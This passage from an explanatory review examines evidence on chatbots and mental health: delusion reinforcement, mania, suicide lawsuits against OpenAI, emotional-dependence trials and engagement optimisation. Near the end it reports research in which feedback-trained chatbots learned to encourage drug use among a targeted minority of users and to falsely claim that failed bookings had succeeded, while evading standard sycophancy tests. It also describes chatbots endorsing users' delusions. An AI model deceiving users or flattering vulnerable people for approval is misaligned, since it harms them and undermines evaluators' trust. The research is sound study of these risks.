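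These percentages describe the 19 logs, not chatbot users in general. The study also has no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well, so it cannot show whether summaries, praise or claims of sentience were more common in the conversations that went wrong.

### Four pathways of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines the order of events in logs that appear to come from the same 19 people Moore and colleagues studied, so its findings cannot independently confirm theirs. A classifier labeled 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how a delusional message from either speaker changed the chance of further ones.

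Delusional messages can influence later messages in a conversation in four ways. In belief reinforcement, the chatbot's messages influence the user's later ones. In belief mirroring, the user's messages influence the chatbot's. In belief entrenchment, users' earlier messages influence their own later ones, and in self-consistency, the chatbot's earlier messages influence its own later ones.

Each delusional message gives its pathway a push, which then fades. The size of the push after *n* turns is

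Influence = β × e^(−λ*n*)

where β is the initial strength, λ is the rate of decay, and *n* counts turns by the speaker under influence. The half-life, the number of turns it takes for half the influence to fade, is 0.693/λ. The model adds up what remains of all earlier pushes to predict the log-odds of a delusional message. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

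The table gives the estimated strength, half-life and average accumulated influence for each pathway. The two middle columns show the formula's results for a single delusional message.

| Pathway | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Left after 1 turn | Left after 5 turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (chatbot to user) | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
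| Mirroring (user to chatbot) | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | under 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Entrenchment (user to self) | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Self-consistency (chatbot to itself) | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.09 |

In the statistical model, a typical participant has about a 5% chance of writing a delusional message if the conversation has contained none so far. A single delusional reply from the chatbot one turn earlier raises that chance to about 8%. The effect is small, but such replies were frequent, and their influence can accumulate.

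Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that soon faded, while the chatbot's effect on itself lasted much longer, possibly because its earlier claims stay in the conversation history. If a delusional message arrived on every turn, the chatbot's influence on itself would build up to about four times that of a single message. The user's influence on the chatbot would grow by less than a third, because the effect of each message fades before the next one arrives. In the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was on average almost three times that of any other pathway.

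They also tested whether users alone drove the process while the chatbot only echoed them. Removing the pathway from chatbot to user made the statistical model fit the logs much worse. The test statistic was 2,988, and by chance alone it would exceed 8 less than 5% of the time.

A better fit still does not prove that the chatbots changed anyone's beliefs. As in Heffner and colleagues' study, the topic of a conversation could affect both speakers' messages. The classifier also labelled each message using the three before it as context, so neighbouring messages could receive similar labels partly because they shared text. When it marked a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. The researchers considered an experiment unethical because it would have meant trying to provoke severe delusions.

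### Mania

Mania is a period of unusually high or irritable mood and high energy, often with racing thoughts, little sleep and sometimes delusions. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed four ways a chatbot might help trigger or prolong it. As *When the market asks no price* (Niculescu, 2026) summarises them, a chatbot could reinforce elation, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage goal-directed activity and reduce sleep.

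These mechanisms could reinforce one another. Suppose a woman has three business ideas in an hour. Her friends would soon tire or suggest that she go to bed, but a chatbot can answer each idea within seconds at three in the morning and turn the last one into a plan. Lost sleep can worsen mania, so she may start the next night's conversation more elated. The upbeat tone that seemed to help people discuss hurt feelings could harm her, because she needs to slow down. Østergaard's mechanisms are hypotheses, and this example shows only how they could combine.

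*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is a case report on a man who had taken psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, and discussed his spiritual awakening with ChatGPT. One reply read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, the reply suggested that he might be at the frontier of human consciousness. These replies endorsed his grandiose beliefs, so it is plausible that they made his delusions worse. But the drug could explain the onset of his illness, and one case cannot show whether he would have recovered sooner without the chatbot.

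### Raine v. OpenAI

Families have also alleged in court that chatbots contributed to deaths. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. His parents allege that it encouraged those thoughts, cut him off from people who loved him and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI designed the product in ways that fostered emotional attachment. If the allegations are true, the case would resemble the process that Dohnány and colleagues describe, including the loss of correction from other people.

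OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility in its November 2025 response. It argued that Adam had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards. According to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT that people close to him had ignored his requests for help.

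The allegations remain unproven. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered Raine and 12 other lawsuits to be coordinated in January 2026. By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

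### Prior illness, reverse causation and missing base rates

The dispute over Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts raises a problem that affects all of this evidence. People who are already ill may use a chatbot heavily because of their illness, which may then get worse for unrelated reasons. But someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts can still be harmed by a bad reply or helped by a good one. Not every report involves a known history of psychosis, either. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* mentions a case of new-onset psychosis after immersive chatbot use, though it describes the evidence on psychosis as sparse.

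Causation may also run the other way, with delusions leading people to chatbots. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for more than a century. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. A person who might once have had delusions about a radio may now have them about ChatGPT. The comparison is limited, because a radio could not reply to a listener's theory and elaborate on it.

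A reply that endorses a delusion may not make it worse than another reply would have. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that simply contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. But the paper's model covered only replies that endorsed delusions, so it cannot show what happened when a chatbot disagreed.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns base rates. Niculescu puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. If, for illustration, 2 in every 10,000 people developed psychosis for the first time each year, 160,000 of 800 million users would do so even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have recent conversations that looked alarming. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 16,000 more cases, but researchers could not distinguish them from the rest using a collection of case reports.

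The available counts do not show whether chatbots make distress or delusion worse, because none includes a rate for similar people who did not use chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. Niculescu mentions a report of 12 hospitalisations in one year.

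Researchers could get closer to an answer by following people with similar psychiatric histories but different chatbot habits. A company could give a less agreeable model to a randomly chosen half of its users before the rest, then compare how often signs of delusion appear in each group. Because the company would be trying to reduce harm, this trial would avoid the ethical objection to provoking delusions on purpose. The company would still need to follow people outside the app, since a user who becomes seriously ill may stop writing to the chatbot.

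## Does repeated use create emotional dependence?

Emotional dependence is easier to study by experiment than delusions are, because researchers can safely ask adults to talk to a more or less friendly chatbot for a month, while trying to provoke delusions would be unethical. In the largest such trial, people whose chatbot behaved like a friend were sadder about stopping and wanted AI companionship more than people whose chatbot was less friendly, but their mental health was no better. The trial did not measure whether people had difficulty limiting their use, which is another sign of dependence.

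### Liking and wanting

The trial is one of two in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Both trials test whether a chatbot could change what its users want, a concern raised in the paper that proposed socioaffective alignment. Hannah Rose Kirk also led that paper.

They rely on a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, as when someone enjoys a café and goes back, but they can separate. For example, a gambler may strongly want to play a slot machine that is no longer much fun.

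A rating taken after one conversation measures how much the user liked it. To find out whether users' desire for more conversations changes in the same way as their liking, researchers need to question the same people over several weeks.

### How a steering vector changes a chatbot's manner

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and expressions of interest in the user. They did this by changing the model's internal calculations, because a participant could have undone a written instruction to act warmly or coldly by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend.

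A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, and the researchers add it to the activations at one layer:

New activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the vector's strength. Suppose one activation is 0.40 and the matching number in the vector is 0.10. With λ at 0.5, the activation becomes 0.45, and with λ at −1 it becomes 0.30. Positive values make the replies warmer and more personal, negative values make them more formal and distant, and 0 leaves the model unchanged.

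To find the right vector, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding answer to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking answer more likely and subtracting it made the other more likely. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal numbers are open to outsiders and which is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

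The method worked well in preliminary tests. In a study of 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked for a different manner midway through a conversation, chatbots given written instructions changed their behaviour by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

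As a side effect, the vector raised scores on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. Participants with a friendlier chatbot probably also had a more agreeable one, so the trials cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### A month of conversations, or only one

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults for the four-week trial, and 1,996 of them talked to the chatbot at least once. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, rated it after each conversation, and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. They also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact at the beginning and end of the month.

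In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session with the chatbot. They returned about a month later, having had no further contact with it. This trial helps show which effects require repeated use.

Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the strength of the chatbot's relationship-seeking (λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), the topic (personal and emotional matters or debates about British government policy), and whether the chatbot received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. Differences between these groups are therefore good evidence of cause and effect.

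The researchers did not randomly assign people to a single session or a month of daily conversations. People who sign up for a month may differ from people who sign up for one session, so comparing the two trials provides weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would.

### Appeal fades while sadness at parting grows

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so each trend accounted for about half of the change. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

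People felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

Participants' desire to keep talking with the AI did not fade. The main measure was separation distress, for which participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" each week. Those with relationship-seeking chatbots scored 6 points higher on average. Scores rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reaction to an ending.

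In this trial, participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and the decline was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. Waning excitement and growing attachment can be signs of a healthy relationship and are common in long friendships and marriages, but people in those relationships usually come to feel better understood.

By the end of the month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots also rated themselves almost 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship, after adjustment for their initial intentions. In the single-session trial, the chatbot's manner made no detectable difference a month later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that repeated use could create a self-reinforcing cycle of demand. Participants who were sadder about parting did intend more strongly to seek AI companionship, but this is a correlation, and nobody checked whether participants acted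 on their intentions.

The topic of conversation affected users' reliance on the chatbot more than the chatbot's manner did. The measure of reliance combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, while a relationship-seeking manner raised it by 2.7. The task probably explains part of the difference between topics, because people can act on advice about a difficult manager more easily than on arguments about government policy. Still, that difference grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

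Participants easily noticed the chatbots' memory, but it made no difference to most outcomes. Relationship-seeking chatbots seemed more personalised even when they remembered nothing. A warm manner may create much of the sense of being known that Kirk and her earlier co-authors expected memory to provide.

### Saying goodbye

People often misreport their feelings, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, so participants who said goodbye used some of their own time to do it.

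In the four-week trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left without doing so. The odds of a goodbye were 2.02 times as high as in the single-session trial, which implies that about 28% of people said goodbye after one session, evidently out of politeness.

The test found mixed support for the idea that a warm manner creates attachment. People most often said goodbye to moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, but they also frequently said goodbye to the coldest version, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not statistically significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

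### The strongest effect comes from moderate warmth

The effects peaked at a λ of 0.5, whereas with many addictive drugs a larger dose produces more dependence. Participants found the chatbot at this setting the most engaging, became most attached to it and were most inclined to seek AI companionship after using it. At full strength, the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims to have lived experiences seem to have put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human.

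To place commercial products on this scale, the researchers had an AI model score relationship-seeking in replies from 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, between the unsteered Llama and the version with the strongest effects.

The comparison is approximate because the trials tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. Two products with the same score for written replies could also affect people differently, and developers have released many models since. Still, the result suggests that chatbots can create attachment without being extravagantly affectionate.

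### No measurable benefit to mental health

Kirk and colleagues found little difference in mental health between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups after a month, though mental health should have improved if people grew attached to a chatbot because it was good for them. On scores combined from the questionnaires, the groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm over four weeks, but not a slower change in loneliness over a year.

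People who discussed emotional subjects finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, because their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, while those who discussed politics did slightly better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the time might have done more good if spent on something else. That interpretation depends on a comparison between trials, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

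### Who wanted more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant, because averages can hide people for whom the two moved in opposite directions. They measured liking by combining ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
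| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23.0% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency formation. This figure is not a rate of addiction, because the classification counted only the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count. The figure also covers all participants, including those with a cold chatbot and those who only discussed politics, so the researchers had to compare the groups to isolate the effect of relationship-seeking.

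They expressed the comparison as a number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio of 1.28 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking chatbot showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a relationship-avoiding one. The difference between emotional and political conversations was also one in 23.

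The number of people per additional case fell to 11 when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot, the combination closest to real AI companionship, with political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one. About 27% of the first group showed the pattern, compared with roughly 18% of the second. Among 1,100 people, the first combination would produce about 100 cases beyond the roughly 200 that would have occurred anyway.

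In this calculation, "harm" means showing the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking. The chatbot's manner did not worsen the average participant's mental health. The evidence for the first figure of 23 is also fairly weak, since the researchers tested only for an increase and obtained a *p*-value of 0.025. A test for a change in either direction would have been borderline significant.

A summary of a 2025 talk by Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes the results as "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, noting that people with severe addictions keep using something despite damage to their health or livelihood, whereas their participants showed no discernible benefit. The trial also fixed the length and frequency of conversations, so participants could not binge or try to cut down.

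### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Participants in another four-week trial could choose how much to use the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

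The latest version of the paper reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. Some accounts of the trial still in circulation differ. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint announcement by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, was based on an earlier version of the analysis. The announcement linked voice modes to better well-being in short use and worse outcomes in prolonged daily use. It also linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use.

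Those earlier patterns depended partly on how long people used the chatbot, which the researchers had not assigned. If an engaging voice led hesitant people to talk for longer, the people who used each voice for an hour would be different sorts of people, even though the original groups were alike. Comparing the conditions overall avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant difference.

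The null result does not prove that the conditions had no effect. Each of the three modes had only about 330 of the 981 participants, so the trial could have missed small differences. The trial also tested a different kind of change from Kirk and colleagues, who altered how much a chatbot claimed feelings or expressed an interest in the user's life. A chatbot can have an engaging tone of voice without doing either.

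The trials' findings on conversation topic are harder to reconcile. Emotional conversations increased reliance in the British trial, but personal conversations did not significantly change dependence in the ChatGPT trial. The trials used different comparison topics and asked different questions, and wanting to discuss a problem with a chatbot tomorrow is much milder than being unable to cope without it.

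Fang and colleagues found that more voluntary use of the chatbot correlated with consistently worse outcomes, regardless of the participants' assigned condition. Participants who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use.

As with the reports of psychosis, heavy use may be a cause of the problem or a result of it, or something else could cause both. A woman whose sister has just moved abroad might feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more often that month, even if neither change affected the other. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people different amounts of use, for instance with daily time limits.

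### ChatGPT logs and surveys

OpenAI's companion study, by Phang and colleagues, examined people's everyday use of ChatGPT, focusing on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. It compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

Twenty-five automated classifiers generally detected more signs of emotional use among power users. Even in that group, only a small minority had emotional exchanges in a large share of their conversations.

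The survey, which 2,333 users from the random sample and 1,743 power users answered in November 2024, found smaller differences. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be distressed by changes in its voice or personality. Most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. The survey reached only those who saw a pop-up on the website and chose to answer, so it may have missed some users of Advanced Voice Mode, which was at first available only on phones.

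The logs and the trial differ on voice and text, perhaps because of self-selection. In a preliminary analysis of almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers assigned people to voice or text in the trial, the text users showed more emotional signs per message. People who want an emotional conversation may prefer to speak, so the higher rates in the voice logs may not mean that speaking to a chatbot makes people more emotional.

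Phang and colleagues found that very heavy use was associated with more signs of emotional dependence, both in the trial and on the platform. Their results can be used to identify people who may need help, but they cannot show how those people became dependent.

Emotional bonds with chatbots appear to be much less common than using them for companionship. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a British and American survey in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

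### Grief when a companion changes

For people who do have such a bond, a software update can feel like losing someone. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology they were asked about.

Julian De Freitas, a business professor at Harvard, later used two chatbot updates to study reactions to a perceived loss as it happened. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how De Freitas's team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after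 each change.

The share of posts with a negative tone rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The updates probably caused the rise, since it came suddenly after each one. Its size is harder to interpret because an unpopular change can bring people to a forum who would not otherwise have posted. The percentages describe posts, and individual users may not have become sadder. Some of the anger may also have come from subscribers who had lost a feature they paid for. As Boles notes, the researchers analysed language without assessing anyone clinically, and Reddit users tend to be unusually committed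 to these products.

The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* includes a Norwegian interview study that followed 25 Replika users over time. Updates and technical faults damaged their trust in the companion and changed what they saw as its identity. Some users grieved and gave up the relationship.

Others try to get the old companion back. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It found that some users write detailed instructions to restore a companion's behaviour after an update, and some move the companion to another company's system. These users seem attached to a particular personality more than to a product.

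Grief after such a change is strong evidence that the companion mattered to someone, but people also grieve for pets and friends without having been unhealthily dependent on them. De Freitas does not consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself and thinks it can make people more resilient, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to a company's decisions. Even a chatbot that passes the test of human ties could fail to provide durable support because of a single update.

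### Attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about whether these bonds are attachment in the psychological sense, and whether heavy use can become an addiction. In attachment theory, a person stays close to an attachment figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, relies on it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, and continuing despite harm. A person can be attached without being addicted. For example, most people are attached to their families in this way.

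A review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues found that existing evidence did not establish either attachment or dependence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, sorted them by technology and compared what each had measured with strict psychological definitions. People did form meaningful connections, but researchers often used "attachment" to mean fondness or companionship, and "dependence" to mean turning to a chatbot for reassurance, which is not a disorder.

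The records of the review's original search were lost, so the team had to reconstruct its set of studies and does not claim to have found every relevant one. The review includes only 12 studies, so it is much safer to conclude that nobody has demonstrated attachment or addiction than that neither exists.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a larger review covering 37 studies of problematic AI use, reached a similar conclusion about measurement. Almost all the studies were surveys, most of them at a single point in time, and more than half used university students. Depression was consistently associated with compulsive use, but the direction of causation was unclear. The team searched for studies in July 2025, too early to find the trials by Kirk and colleagues.

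In many of the questionnaires, researchers assumed the dependence they were supposed to test for. They often copied criteria from scales for gaming, smartphones or social media, and one study included seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another study's scale combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a preference for using ChatGPT to find information. On that scale, a student who prefers ChatGPT to a search engine would score higher for dependence. Dagnino and colleagues add that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis.

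Other researchers think the evidence is already strong enough to use these terms. In a Harvard D3 article about his work, De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" and argues that they may exceed human partners in some respects. A companion answers at any hour, offers steady affirmation and carries little risk of rejection, so it may trigger behaviour people normally direct at those closest to them. The disagreement with Impram and Szabo is largely about the standard of proof. Reports of closeness and grief make attachment plausible, but they don't show that a companion works as a secure base.

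The main evidence for addiction comes from people who describe having a problem. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes users absorbed in role-play, users attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and users caught in endless questions and answers. According to Neuroscience News, these users described disrupted work and relationships and failed attempts to quit. Those are recognised signs of addiction, and stronger evidence than a high score on a borrowed questionnaire. However, the accounts cannot show how common such problems are or whether the chatbot caused them.

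The clinical literature is also divided. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* proposes a behavioural addiction framework for intense chatbot use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the anger and distress after Replika's 2023 update to withdrawal, but does not classify them as clinically diagnosable. The comparison with withdrawal is particularly uncertain because anger and distress also follow a bereavement or a breakup.

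The trials by Kirk and colleagues provide part of the missing evidence. The researchers measured sadness at separation, and their questions about discussing problems between sessions come close to measuring comfort-seeking. They did not test whether the chatbot helped people explore the world or whether anyone lost control of their use.

To test attachment more directly, researchers could give long-term users a mildly stressful task and then let them talk to either their own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot with the same abilities. If their own companion calmed them more, it would be providing comfort that a replacement could not. To test whether the companion also serves as a secure base, researchers could see whether users were more willing to attempt something difficult, such as contacting an estranged friend, when they knew the companion would be available afterwards.

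To establish addiction, researchers would have to follow heavy users for months, using clinical interviews and records of their actual use. They could also ask a randomly chosen group to take a break, then measure cravings, relapses, sleep, work and contact with other people. The man in the opening example would not count as addicted just because he opens the app every night and would miss it if it disappeared. The case would be much stronger if he had repeatedly tried and failed to stop, and had kept talking to it until three in the morning after his employer warned him about arriving late.

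## Does optimising for engagement strengthen the loop?

In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, researchers set each chatbot's warmth. A company can instead base it on users' reactions, by keeping whatever makes people rate a reply highly, come back or stay longer. This is engagement optimisation, which means training or designing a system to increase how often, how long or how willingly people use it. Companies' own experiments show that it can increase use and make a chatbot's tone more positive. They provide much less evidence about how users feel afterwards, because they mainly counted reactions, messages and return visits.

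### From a signal to a changed chatbot

Engagement can shape a chatbot in three ways. One is through training on users' immediate ratings, which makes replies like those that earned a thumbs-up more common for everyone. People then rate the changed chatbot, and those ratings are used in the next round of training.

A company can also choose between finished versions of a model by retention (the share of users who come back) or by time spent. In an A/B test, it gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. It may then release the version that brought more people back without knowing why they returned. If the reason was flattery, the next version will start from a more flattering model.

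Finally, designers can write features that discourage leaving, such as a reply to "goodbye" that hints at a secret. They measure how many people stay, and keep the feature if enough do. Anyone who replies also gives the chatbot another message to respond to.

Ratings and return visits arrive within seconds or days, while a change in well-being may take weeks to appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thousands of people tell a chatbot that their old friends have forgotten them. A reply that blames the friends gets a thumbs-up from 80% of recipients, but a month later the recipients' average well-being has fallen by 2 points. A reply that acknowledges the hurt and suggests messaging one friend gets a thumbs-up from only 60%, but its recipients' average well-being rises by 3 points.

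At first the chatbot gives each reply half the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the blaming reply by 80/60, the chatbot gives that reply about 81% of the time after five rounds.

| | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that blame the friends | 50% | 81% |
| Approval | 70% | 76% |
| Average change in well-being after a month | +0.5 | −1.0 |

A company that tracked only approval would see an improvement. One that also measured well-being would still have to give it enough weight. If each point of well-being counted as *w* points of approval, the blaming reply would score 80 − 2*w* and the other 60 + 3*w*, so the more helpful reply would score higher only if *w* were above 4. The conflict between approval and well-being is an assumption of the example, though, and where people prefer the reply that helps them, the same training does good.

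### Training on ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, they trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some simulated users wanted support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Others asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see.

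Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded. This is unsurprising if every user rewards such replies, so the researchers also ran the drug-use conversations, and others like them, with only 2% of users doing so. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, so it had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest score. It could do this because the simulated users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or overdependent, although Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on that particular hint.

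Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying but led it to talk people out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and a chatbot that misbehaved with only 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training.

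Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and their instructions determined what the simulated users would reward. The experiments therefore show what training could produce if some real users gave similar feedback, but they are not evidence that training has had this effect on a commercial chatbot.

For a later test with real users, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3) alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

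The strongest version received 28% more hearts than the version without the added reward, an increase from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The strongest version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version, and both versions also scored lower on safety.

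The training also led the chatbot to end conversations, which a simple account of engagement would not predict. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. People often left a heart as they finished a chat, so the reward model had come to score farewells more highly. The strongest version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not tried to leave.

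Training on ratings can make a chatbot warmer and less helpful while also giving people fewer reasons to keep talking. The effect depends on what the ratings capture and who gives them. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand, yet training on those reactions changed the chatbot's tone for everyone who used that version. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active the following week, but this correlation could arise because happier or keener users both give more hearts and return more often.

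### Choosing versions by return visits and conversation length

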